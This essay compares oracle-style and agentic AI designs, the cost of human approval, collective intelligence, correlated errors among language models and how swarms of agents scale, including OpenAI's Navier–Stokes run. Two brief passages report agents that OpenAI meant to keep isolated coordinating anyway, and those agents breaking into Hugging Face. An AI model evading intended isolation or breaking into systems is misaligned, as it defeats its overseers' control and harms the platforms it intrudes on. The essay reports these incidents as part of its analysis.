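LawZero (2025) proposes drug discovery as one use for the Scientist AI. Suppose a company wants a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The oracle suggests a batch of molecules, a laboratory makes and tests them, and the company includes the results in its next question. The company needs 20 rounds. Each round takes 14 days in the laboratory, plus 3 days for a chemist to read the suggestions, check them and place the order. The oracle's computing time is negligible.

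The design work then takes 340 days. An agent that made equally good suggestions and placed the orders itself would need 280, so the chemist adds 60 days. If a robotic laboratory cut each round of testing to one day, the work would take 80 days with the chemist and 20 with the agent. The chemist would still add 60 days, but the agent would now be four times as fast.

If trials and approval then take another eight years, 60 days is less than 2% of the total time. But for a drug that will earn $1 billion a year, a 60-day delay costs about $160 million in sales, and if the drug would save 10,000 lives a year, about 1,600 people die because of the delay.

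The agent also needs people to decide which disease to treat and which side effects are acceptable, and regulators have to approve human trials whoever or whatever designed the molecule. The oracle's extra delay comes only from people approving orders between rounds of experiments. The company could shorten this delay by approving some orders in advance, such as any under $5,000 that use only listed ingredients. Software could then send the oracle's suggestions straight to the laboratory, but the whole system would be an agent within narrow limits, because it would choose its own experiments and react to the results.

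### The argument that competition favours agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that many organizations will do what this company did, because AIs that only compute and advise, which Gwern calls tools, will be less useful and less intelligent than agents.

The argument that autonomous agents are more useful starts with their speed. An agent that takes 1,000 steps of ten seconds each finishes in under three hours. If a person spends five minutes approving each step, the approvals add 83 hours, or about two working weeks. In high-frequency trading, prices would change long before anyone could approve a trade.

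People can approve limits in advance instead of individual steps. Trading programs, for example, are among the most autonomous software in use, but they can take only a few kinds of action. An automatic guardrail could also check each step at machine speed. Both methods preserve some control without the delay of human approval, but they let the system act, so it is no longer a pure oracle. In slow work such as drug trials, the delay hardly matters, and a pure oracle could still be practical.

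Gwern argues that agents would be more intelligent because a system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run, when to look something up and how long to think. In the earlier example, choosing its own tests let the agent find the safe temperature in 10 tests instead of about 680. If Gwern is right, an oracle would be less capable than an agent even if its users had unlimited patience.

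But an oracle can choose experiments without running them. In the liver example, the Predictor's uncertainty about liver damage is 0.71 bits. If a laboratory tests whether the liver makes the toxic product, the estimated risk of damage becomes either 60% or 2%, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.39 bits. The Predictor can calculate this average for every available test and recommend the test with the lowest one. A person then has to run the test, which is slower than having an agent run it, but the data need not be worse.

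Choices about computation are harder to hand over, because a system may make thousands of them while answering a single question. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to make such choices, as long as its training rewards only more accurate predictions. That seems a reasonable compromise, but much of Gwern's point still holds, because the component chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of an aim, even if the aim is only to get the answer right.

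Another reply is that a system gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict fixed data, and that making it an agent adds comparatively little. Evidence for this includes Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning yields at least a thousand times less information per hour than pretraining. But a small amount of information can be very useful if it isn't in the pretraining text, such as information about which of its own methods a model can rely on. The leading models get both kinds of training, so we can't infer from their results how capable a model trained only on prediction would be.

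Gwern concludes that organizations with agents will outcompete those without them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise says that companies are making their AIs more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Some customers, such as a hospital worried about liability, will prefer a system that only advises. A law could also require human approval for certain actions, but it would have to bind competitors too, or those who ignored it would gain an advantage.

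Still, an argument about competition predicts which systems companies will build, and a workable design can lose in the market. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system built around an honest Predictor can search, use tools and act, because separate software can do these things under explicit rules. They haven't yet designed such a system, which would be an agent with a non-agentic core, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its current research is going in this direction.

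### Drexler's forecast and what companies built

Drexler expected many specialized services, each superhuman at its own task, to add up to general intelligence. AI companies mostly took the opposite route, training broad models on text about almost everything, then giving them tools and training them to act. A general-purpose model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the same kind of model writes software and answers medical questions. This route probably won partly because it cost less, since a company that trained a thousand separate services would have to teach each one language and common sense.

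Drexler also underestimated how central agents would become, but his model of AI as bounded services describes quite well how companies sell AI. A customer sends a request and pays for the computing it uses, and the work ends when the result arrives. Companies run the same AI system for millions of customers without combining their requests into a single plan. Even a coding agent that spends an hour choosing its own actions is a bounded service if it stops once it has fixed the bug.

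A system can be both a service and an agent, because "service" describes the limits of the job and "agent" describes how the system does it. Those limits constrain the system less as jobs get longer. An agent with a week of work and a large budget has far more to decide than a program translating a contract by noon, even though both have to stop when they finish.

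## How a group of AI systems could outthink its members

Drexler's collection of services could do things that no single service in it can. Many other groups have this property, and people use "collective intelligence" or "swarm intelligence" for several quite different kinds of group.

- In an ant colony, simple members follow local rules. Ants that find food leave a scented trail on the way home, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. Ants on a shorter route return sooner, so its trail builds up faster, and the colony settles on that route although no ant has compared the two.
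- In other groups, a coordinator splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results.
- In a market, specialists sell each other services, and prices steer the work. Comprehensive AI Services could take this form.
- Many copies of one model can work on the same problem separately, and a person or a program then picks or combines their answers.

A swarm of AI agents is organized a little like an ant colony, since its members coordinate largely among themselves. Nearly all of a colony's intelligence comes from how the ants interact, because an ant can do very little alone. But each agent in a swarm is as capable as the language model behind it, which can already do a great deal alone, so it is harder for a swarm to outthink its members.

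### Group agents and corporations

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a group agent as an organized group that is an agent in its own right, an idea from his earlier work with Philip Pettit. Like any agent, it must be able to represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and to act on both. A firm does this through its accounts, its targets and its staff. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, because each striker's own aims explain what they do together. List argues that social scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to think they are agents.

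A group agent's view can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three people must decide whether to launch a product, and should launch it only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. If the group votes on safety and profit and then decides from those results whether to launch, it will launch a product that two of its three members would not. List cites formal results of this kind to support the claim that a group's beliefs are more than a tally of its members' beliefs.

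A group can be an agent without being clever. A badly run ministry is a group agent, but 500 copies of a model that work separately on the same theorem are not, even if one of them proves it.

List regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronic hardware. If so, large corporations are already very large AIs, though AISafety.info argues that they are superintelligent only in a limited sense. In Bostrom's terms, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, since together their employees can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. A shop chain can respond to a thief as fast as one employee can move, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that this is only because managers worked out the procedure beforehand,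 perhaps over months.

Large groups of people also lack quality superintelligence. In 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by online vote. A corporation could not meet the bar that Genewein and colleagues set either, because it would have to outperform about as many experts as a large corporation has employees.

AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Whether this is right depends on how small each physicist's chance was. If an average physicist had a one-in-a-million chance per year of discovering the theory, and the others would have recognized it, ten thousand of them would have needed about a century. A million equally able AI copies running at ten times human speed would need about five weeks. If the chance were zero, or if nobody could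 recognize the right theory, adding more copies would not help.

### Voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a large enough group of mediocre judges can be almost infallible. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges choose between two options, and each is independently right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

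If $p$ is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with $n$ and approaches 1. With $p=60\%$, a majority of 11 judges is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. On average 60.6 of the 101 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number of right votes falls at least about two standard deviations below average. If $p$ is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. With $p=40\%$, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

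The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods.

Suppose that half the time all 101 judges share one verdict, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they vote independently, which makes the majority right 98% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in $0.5\times60\%+0.5\times98\%$ of cases, or about 79%. Adding judges could raise this to 80% at most, because in the other 20% of cases everyone shares a wrong verdict. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability of a situation in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

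Researchers often summarize the loss as an effective number of independent voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two members' errors. It can't exceed $1/\rho$, so a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten. The formula describes how much the share of right votes fluctuates, and it can mislead about accuracy. The 101 judges who share a verdict half the time have a correlation of 0.5 and count as only two voters, yet their 79% accuracy matches that of 15 independent judges.

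### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model can gain from voting only if they make different mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models from different companies, which should differ more than copies do, but even these are very similar.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Some of this agreement is expected, because certain wrong answers tempt nearly everyone. A bigger problem for large groups is that more accurate models made more similar errors,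 even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and many of the items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may come from a shared reading of the sentence rather than faulty reasoning.

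Two other papers found the same problem in tasks with clearer answers. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested models from three companies on predictions about shares. Their errors correlated at 0.96, making the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from earlier research.

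*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. A majority vote could still be useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

Multiple-choice tests allow little variety, so *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the evidence weaker than it had seemed. The original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Some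 similarity remained in the reanalysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied, though not necessarily better.

Variety seems to improve results. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two agents with different set-ups can match or beat sixteen identical ones. In one test, groups of sixteen agents voted on school mathematics problems and got 89.7% right, or 92.1% when each agent had a different role. When the agents debated the problems, the scores fell to 83.3% and 88.1%, possibly because one agent's mistake could spread to the others. These were small models, and the best current ones might gain less from role-play or lose less from debate.

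### Repeated attempts

A group with a verifier can succeed even if each attempt has only a one-in-1,000 chance of success. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 63% of the time in 1,000 attempts and 95% of the time in 3,000.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that such figures are an upper limit, because they assume the model is equally likely to solve every problem. Suppose instead that for one problem in a hundred, 10% of its attempts succeed, and that it never solves the other 99. The average success rate is still one in 1,000, but 1,000 attempts at each problem will solve only 1% of the problems. In the data Bay and Yearick examined, attempts at the same problem were almost independent, so most of the shortfall came from some problems being much harder than others.

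Without a verifier, voting can make the group less accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives various other answers otherwise. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time, but a vote among 1,000 attempts will almost certainly pick that wrong answer.

A group is easy to overrate when one of its members has the right answer. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. A right answer somewhere in the group is more impressive when guessing is hopeless, as with a long proof.

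### Division of labour

Voting and repeated attempts both put many members on the same problem. A group can instead give each member a different part if the task can be split and the members have different knowledge or skills.

Suppose a project needs chemistry, law and software. Each member specializes in one of these subjects, with a 90% chance of doing that work correctly and a 30% chance in each of the other two. Working alone, a member completes the project correctly 8% of the time ($0.9\times0.3\times0.3$). A team with one specialist in each subject does so 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). Three chemists who divide the work also succeed 8% of the time, though they would finish sooner.

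This calculation assumes that the parts don't affect each other. If a legal problem forces the chemist to start again with a different compound, the two specialists have to exchange a lot of information, and much of the benefit may disappear.

Genewein and colleagues say that specialization in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the specialists are usually the same general model with different instructions. Most of a group's gain tends to come from its members working in parallel. People specialize largely because a lifetime is too short to learn everything, but that reason applies much less to a model trained on text about nearly every subject.

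Identical copies can still become different by reading different things during a task. A copy that has spent a day reading a company's tax records has information that a copy analysing laboratory results lacks, and the two sets of documents together might not fit in one context window. The multiple-choice studies gave every model the same question and information, so they provide little evidence about groups that divide the reading.

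### Central and decentralized coordination

In a centrally coordinated group, one member collects reports and assigns tasks. In a decentralized group, members choose their own work, guided by prices, auctions or a shared list. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could do well with either, and that AI could make central coordination work in groups so large that people would need many layers of management.

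A company of 10,000 workers in which each manager can keep track of ten people needs 1,111 managers in four layers. News from the lowest managers is summarized three times on its way to the top, and if each summary loses a fifth of what matters, only 51% gets there. The company needs these layers because people take in information slowly. If every worker wrote a 200-word report each day, the chief executive would have to read two million words, which takes 133 hours at 250 words a minute. A language model could read them far faster, though perhaps in batches. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that can more or less talk to every employee.

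Copies that share a memory could need even fewer layers of management. Human managers spend much of their time explaining the background to a task, settling misunderstandings between departments and making sure employees work towards the company's aims. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and use words in the same way, so a short note may be enough to explain a task. A copy that takes over a task can read everything its predecessor recorded. Copies with the same goal should need less supervision, although two copies with different assignments might still compete for computing power.

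A coordinator can be a bottleneck even if it reads quickly. If it takes one second to decide what each of 10,000 agents should do next, a full round takes 2.8 hours, and agents that finish early have to wait. Running several copies of the coordinator shortens the wait, but then the copies have to coordinate with each other. Agents that take the next unclaimed job from a shared list don't have to wait. In an auction, each agent could bid the resources it would need for a job, and the lowest bidder would get it, so no single agent would need to know what all the others are good at. Neither method helps much with decisions that affect the whole group, such as whether to abandon the main approach.

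Coordination can also arise without anyone planning it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated but that worked together and achieved things none could have achieved alone.

A shared memory also makes a group's members more likely to make the same errors. If one agent wrongly records that a method doesn't work, 500 copies may all avoid it. A group can guard against this by keeping a few members away from the shared memory and having them work on the main questions from scratch. They will often repeat others' work, but five such members out of 500 would use only 1% of the group's effort.

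## How much a larger swarm adds

The best-known result from a swarm is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI published on September 8, 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that breaks down this way if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. In this flow, a vortex spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, this resolved one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open.

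### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few easier problems. They divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

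The agents first succeeded on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that these equations can break down even without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

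People encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

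The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of output. On average, each of the 10,000 agents wrote 13 million tokens and sent a message every 20 minutes. That is about 48,000 tokens for every message, so the agents did most of their thinking alone. They probably also read only a small part of what the others sent. If messages averaged 200 tokens, an agent that read all of them would have read 540 million tokens, about 40 times as many as it wrote.

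The dispute over credit is about where the approach came from. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised a method called forcing, which makes the equations break down by choosing the outside force, a term most experts had ignored. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Alpöge about a year earlier, and that in August 2026 the pair used it to make the Euler equations break down. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted the same method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, replied that its model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, but Scientific American notes that the model's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

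OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also recognizes that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

The search was also more impressive if the agents had to discover the use of forcing than if they started with it. The official problem includes versions with an outside force, OpenAI assigned groups to those versions, and the agents may have found earlier work on forcing in their copy of the internet.

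### Separating the swarm from the model

The run combined an unusually large swarm with a model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", so either could explain the result. The Euler proof suggests that the model's capability explains much of it, because that proof was also a major result and took at most 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI could learn more by repeating the run with one thing changed each time. If 10,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra failed, the new model was probably essential. If 10,000 copies of the new model succeeded without exchanging messages, the benefit of the swarm came from the number of attempts rather than cooperation. A run with 100 agents would test whether the group had to be so large. OpenAI's account includes none of these comparisons.

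The most obvious comparison, one agent with the whole budget of 130 billion tokens, isn't practical. Each agent wrote about 41 tokens a second, so a single agent would need 100 years to use that budget.

### The parallel-returns exponent

Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026) treats a swarm as another way of spending test-time compute and estimates how much of it goes to waste. If $N$ agents each write $t$ tokens, the swarm does about as well as one agent that writes

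$$N^{\lambda}\,t$$

tokens. The exponent $\lambda$ is the parallel-returns exponent. At $\lambda=1$ nothing is lost, and at $\lambda=0$ the extra agents are useless. Economists use the same measure for research teams and call the loss "stepping on toes", because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

Clark (2026) quotes Ord's main figures in *Import AI 475*. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working at the same time they could in theory finish in half the time. This speedup corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$, because $4^{0.5}=2$. More generally, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as having one agent write three to five times as many tokens, which puts $\lambda$ between about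 0.5 and 0.7.

If this held at any size, 10,000 agents would do as much as one agent working 100 to 630 times as long. A single agent would need between one and six years to do what the OpenAI swarm did in 88 hours, but the swarm writes 16 to 100 times as many tokens. Ord therefore concludes that the main reason to use a swarm is to save time.

These figures for 10,000 agents are very uncertain because they extend the pattern from a swarm of four by a factor of 2,500. $\lambda$ may not stay the same over that range, and it may differ between a proof and a piece of software. A different curve that fits the four-agent result equally well gives a very different answer.

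### Steps that must follow one another

That curve comes from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that some parts of a job can't run in parallel. If a share $p$ of the work can be divided among $N$ workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

$$S(N)=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}$$

However large $N$ becomes, this can't exceed $1/(1-p)$. A job that is 95% divisible can never go more than 20 times as fast.

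Under Amdahl's law, if two thirds of a task can be divided among agents, four agents will finish it in half the time one agent would take, the same speedup as in Ord's comparison. The table shows how much the predictions differ for larger swarms.

| Agents | Power law, $\lambda=0.5$ | Power law, $\lambda=0.7$ | Amdahl's law, one third sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
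| 100 | 10 | 25 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 3.0 |

Under Amdahl's law, 10,000 agents can produce a 100-fold gain only if at most about 1% of the work is sequential. A 630-fold gain would require that share to be at most about 0.15%.

The law also assumes that coordination takes no effort. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) corrects for this by replacing $N$ with $NE$, where $E$ is the fraction of the agents' effort left after coordination. If a job is 90% divisible, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one agent when $E$ is 1, and 3.6 times as fast when $E$ is 0.5.

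*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of agents on three programming jobs whose work was arranged to be mostly parallel, mixed or mostly sequential. As Amdahl's law predicts, larger teams generally helped more when the work was more parallel, though the results depended on the model. In the mostly sequential version, only 20% of the work could be divided, so even a perfect team could have been at most 1.25 times as fast as one agent.

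Real projects rarely split neatly into a parallel part and a sequential part. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) instead models a task as a graph of steps, each of which can start only when the earlier steps it depends on are complete. A coordinator starts a new agent on any step that is ready and unclaimed. Chai based the shape of the graphs on two real searches for better training methods, one for pretraining a language model and one for training an image generator. In both, most steps were variations on earlier attempts.

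A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as the first step. With Chai's settings, all the steps together take roughly 3,000 units of time and the longest chain takes about 94, so no swarm could finish the task more than about 30 times as fast as one agent. Most agents in a swarm of 10,000 would have nothing to do, because there are only about 723 steps.

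Finishing every step matters less than finding a good recipe, which Chai scores separately. In the language-model search, the best recipe was 94% of the way down the graph, so reaching it required a long chain of improvements. Extra agents can help at each stage by trying several variations at once. In the deepest layer, only about one variation in three improves on the recipe it came from. Four tries raise the chance of at least one improvement to 80%, and ten raise it to 98%. Beyond that, more agents mainly make the improvement larger, and the next layer still can't start until the result is in.

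Other tasks are almost entirely parallel. Suppose one approach in 1,000 works, and testing an approach takes a week. One agent would need about ten years on average, while 1,000 agents each testing a different approach would finish in a week. The search for a proof may have been partly like this, since OpenAI had its groups try different approaches. But working through a promising approach is harder to divide among agents, because later lemmas often depend on earlier ones.

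### Controlled comparisons

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison so far. It tested a single agent against four kinds of group, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Depending on the kind of group, the agents worked separately, followed a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined coordination with debate. The groups had the same tools, instructions and computing budget as the single agent.

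| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best group, relative change | Worst group, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Over all tasks and kinds of group, the average change was −0.3%. Groups did well at financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. But crafting an object in Minecraft took a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. One group assigned the crafting to one agent and gave two others unnecessary jobs, researching the recipe and checking the inventory.

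Kim and colleagues also report that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. This would count against swarms of strong models, but the evidence is fairly weak. The statistical term behind the threshold was no longer significant once the team accounted for the similarity of results within each set of tasks. The office tasks don't fit the threshold either, since a single agent succeeded on 63% of them and the debating groups still did better.

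A bigger limitation is the budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens for a whole trial. Each agent in the Navier–Stokes run wrote about 2,700 times as many. With a small fixed budget, groups spend much of it on talking. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for what is left. If $K$ agents share $B$ tokens over $T$ rounds of discussion, and instructions and message histories use up $C$ tokens per agent, each agent has

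$$\frac{B-KC}{KT}$$

tokens to think with in each round. With a budget of 20,000 and $C=500$, a single agent working in one round has 19,500. Five agents that hold three rounds have only 1,167 each per round. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses the same trade-off to estimate the best group size, because every agent added to a debate leaves less room for thinking and more for the others to read.

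Many reported gains also disappear when single agents and groups have equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of group, using the same number of thinking tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents matched or beat the groups with all three families of models, except when the single agents had trouble using the information in their context. That exception could matter a great deal for long projects, in which the material doesn't fit into one agent's context window.

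Studies that vary the number of agents mostly stop below ten. In Kim and colleagues' tests with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and debating groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building a web application used the fewest tokens each when there were about eight of them, though total token use kept rising as agents were added. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the application. *AIRA_2* (2026) ran AI research agents in groups of one to eight for up to 72 hours and fitted a curve to their scores. The curve approaches a perfect score by assumption as the number of agents grows, so it isn't evidence of whether a thousand agents would come close to one.

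### Better coordination in the SQLite experiment

One experiment with much larger swarms suggests that the losses depend heavily on how the agents coordinate. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had swarms rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835 pages of documentation. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares Cursor's older way of organizing its swarm with a newer one, using the same models and time limit. In both, planner agents divide up the work and worker agents write the code. The agents never saw the tests that Cursor used to grade the result.

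After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models. The old ones passed between 11% and 77%. Cursor paused one old swarm, which ran on Grok 4.5, before the end of its second hour. Its agents had saved changes to the code about 70 times as fast as those in the new swarm, but much of this work was wasted. They ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which happen when two agents change the same part of a file and someone has to reconcile the versions. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old swarm, 1,173 agents had worked on a single file, and planners unaware of each other had created three separate SQL packages.

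Both swarms with Claude Fable 5 as the planner eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's database engine took 64,305 lines of code and the new one's took 9,908. The same models can waste most of their effort or very little, depending on the software that connects them, so $\lambda$ isn't a fixed property of a model.

The choice of workers also greatly affected the cost. A new swarm using only GPT-5.5 cost $10,565, while one in which Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model wrote the code cost $1,339 and got similar results. Extra agents therefore don't all need to be copies of the best model, and counting only a swarm's tokens can overstate its cost.

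The experiment doesn't show that a swarm beats one agent. Cursor also had Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 build the database alone but graded those runs only informally, and Lin expects that both did well. Lin suspects that swarms gain more from using context well than from working in parallel. A planner never fills its context with details of the code, and a worker can concentrate on one small piece. If Lin is right, a swarm could complete projects where a single agent would lose track, however long it worked. Testing this would take properly graded solo runs on projects larger than SQLite.

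### Whether swarms add intelligence or only speed

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that larger swarms will lead to superintelligence. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that adding agents helps people solve many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Without a breakthrough in dividing up problems, he finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. But he says there is less experimental data than one would like.

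Ord's exponent helps explain why the gains shrink. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens raises a single agent's success rate on a set of hard problems by ten percentage points. With $\lambda=0.5$, getting the same ten points from a swarm takes 100 times as many agents. If the single agent stops improving beyond some number of tokens, a swarm that only substitutes for more tokens stops improving too.

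However, speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice. If a proof would take one agent six years and a swarm four days, the swarm makes the problem solvable for anyone who can't wait six years. The definition of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use also has a time limit. Naam's argument is strongest for problems that need an idea the model would never produce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a related distinction by treating the new thinking in a task as the sequential part of Amdahl's law, so agents speed up only the routine work. People can still use agents to solve more routine problems in the same time.

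The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, replied in the introduction that diminishing returns to swarms may not matter much while the models keep improving so quickly. This is a good reply to anyone who reads Naam's argument as a forecast of slow progress, but Smith concedes the point about swarms, since most of the progress would come from better models.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania, had been more optimistic a few weeks earlier. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), he says he used to expect that people would have to design organizations for AI agents as carefully as they build companies. The Navier–Stokes run changed his mind. He thinks that OpenAI provided very little structure and that the agents worked out for themselves how to share ideas within each group.

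If he's right, swarms can grow without people managing them, which removes one possible limit on their size. But he doesn't measure how much each extra agent adds, so his essay doesn't answer Naam's main claim. He may also underestimate the human contribution. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to the most promising one, gave them the Euler result and had Codex pass ideas between groups. Cursor's old swarm shows how badly agents can organize themselves without the right tools.

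Other replies predict that coordination will improve. Clark cites the cooperating agents that METR investigated, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and thinks larger gains are possible as people learn to make agents cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many groups of agents depend on elaborate prompts, and expects developers to train agents to cooperate instead. Improved coordination that raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7 would make a swarm of four only 1.3 times as productive, but a swarm of 10,000 more than six times as productive, provided the task has enough independent work to keep them all busy.

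## AI systems that do scientific research

Science could keep a very large swarm busy, because there are always more ideas to test than people to test them. Research goes through a cycle:

- Choose a question.
- Form hypotheses that might answer it.
- Design tests and run them.
- Interpret the results.
- Decide what to do next, which may be another test, a new hypothesis or a different question.

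For example, a chemist who wants a longer-lasting battery might suspect that the liquid inside it breaks down. If test cells with two different liquids wear out equally fast, the chemist drops that idea and looks at the electrodes.

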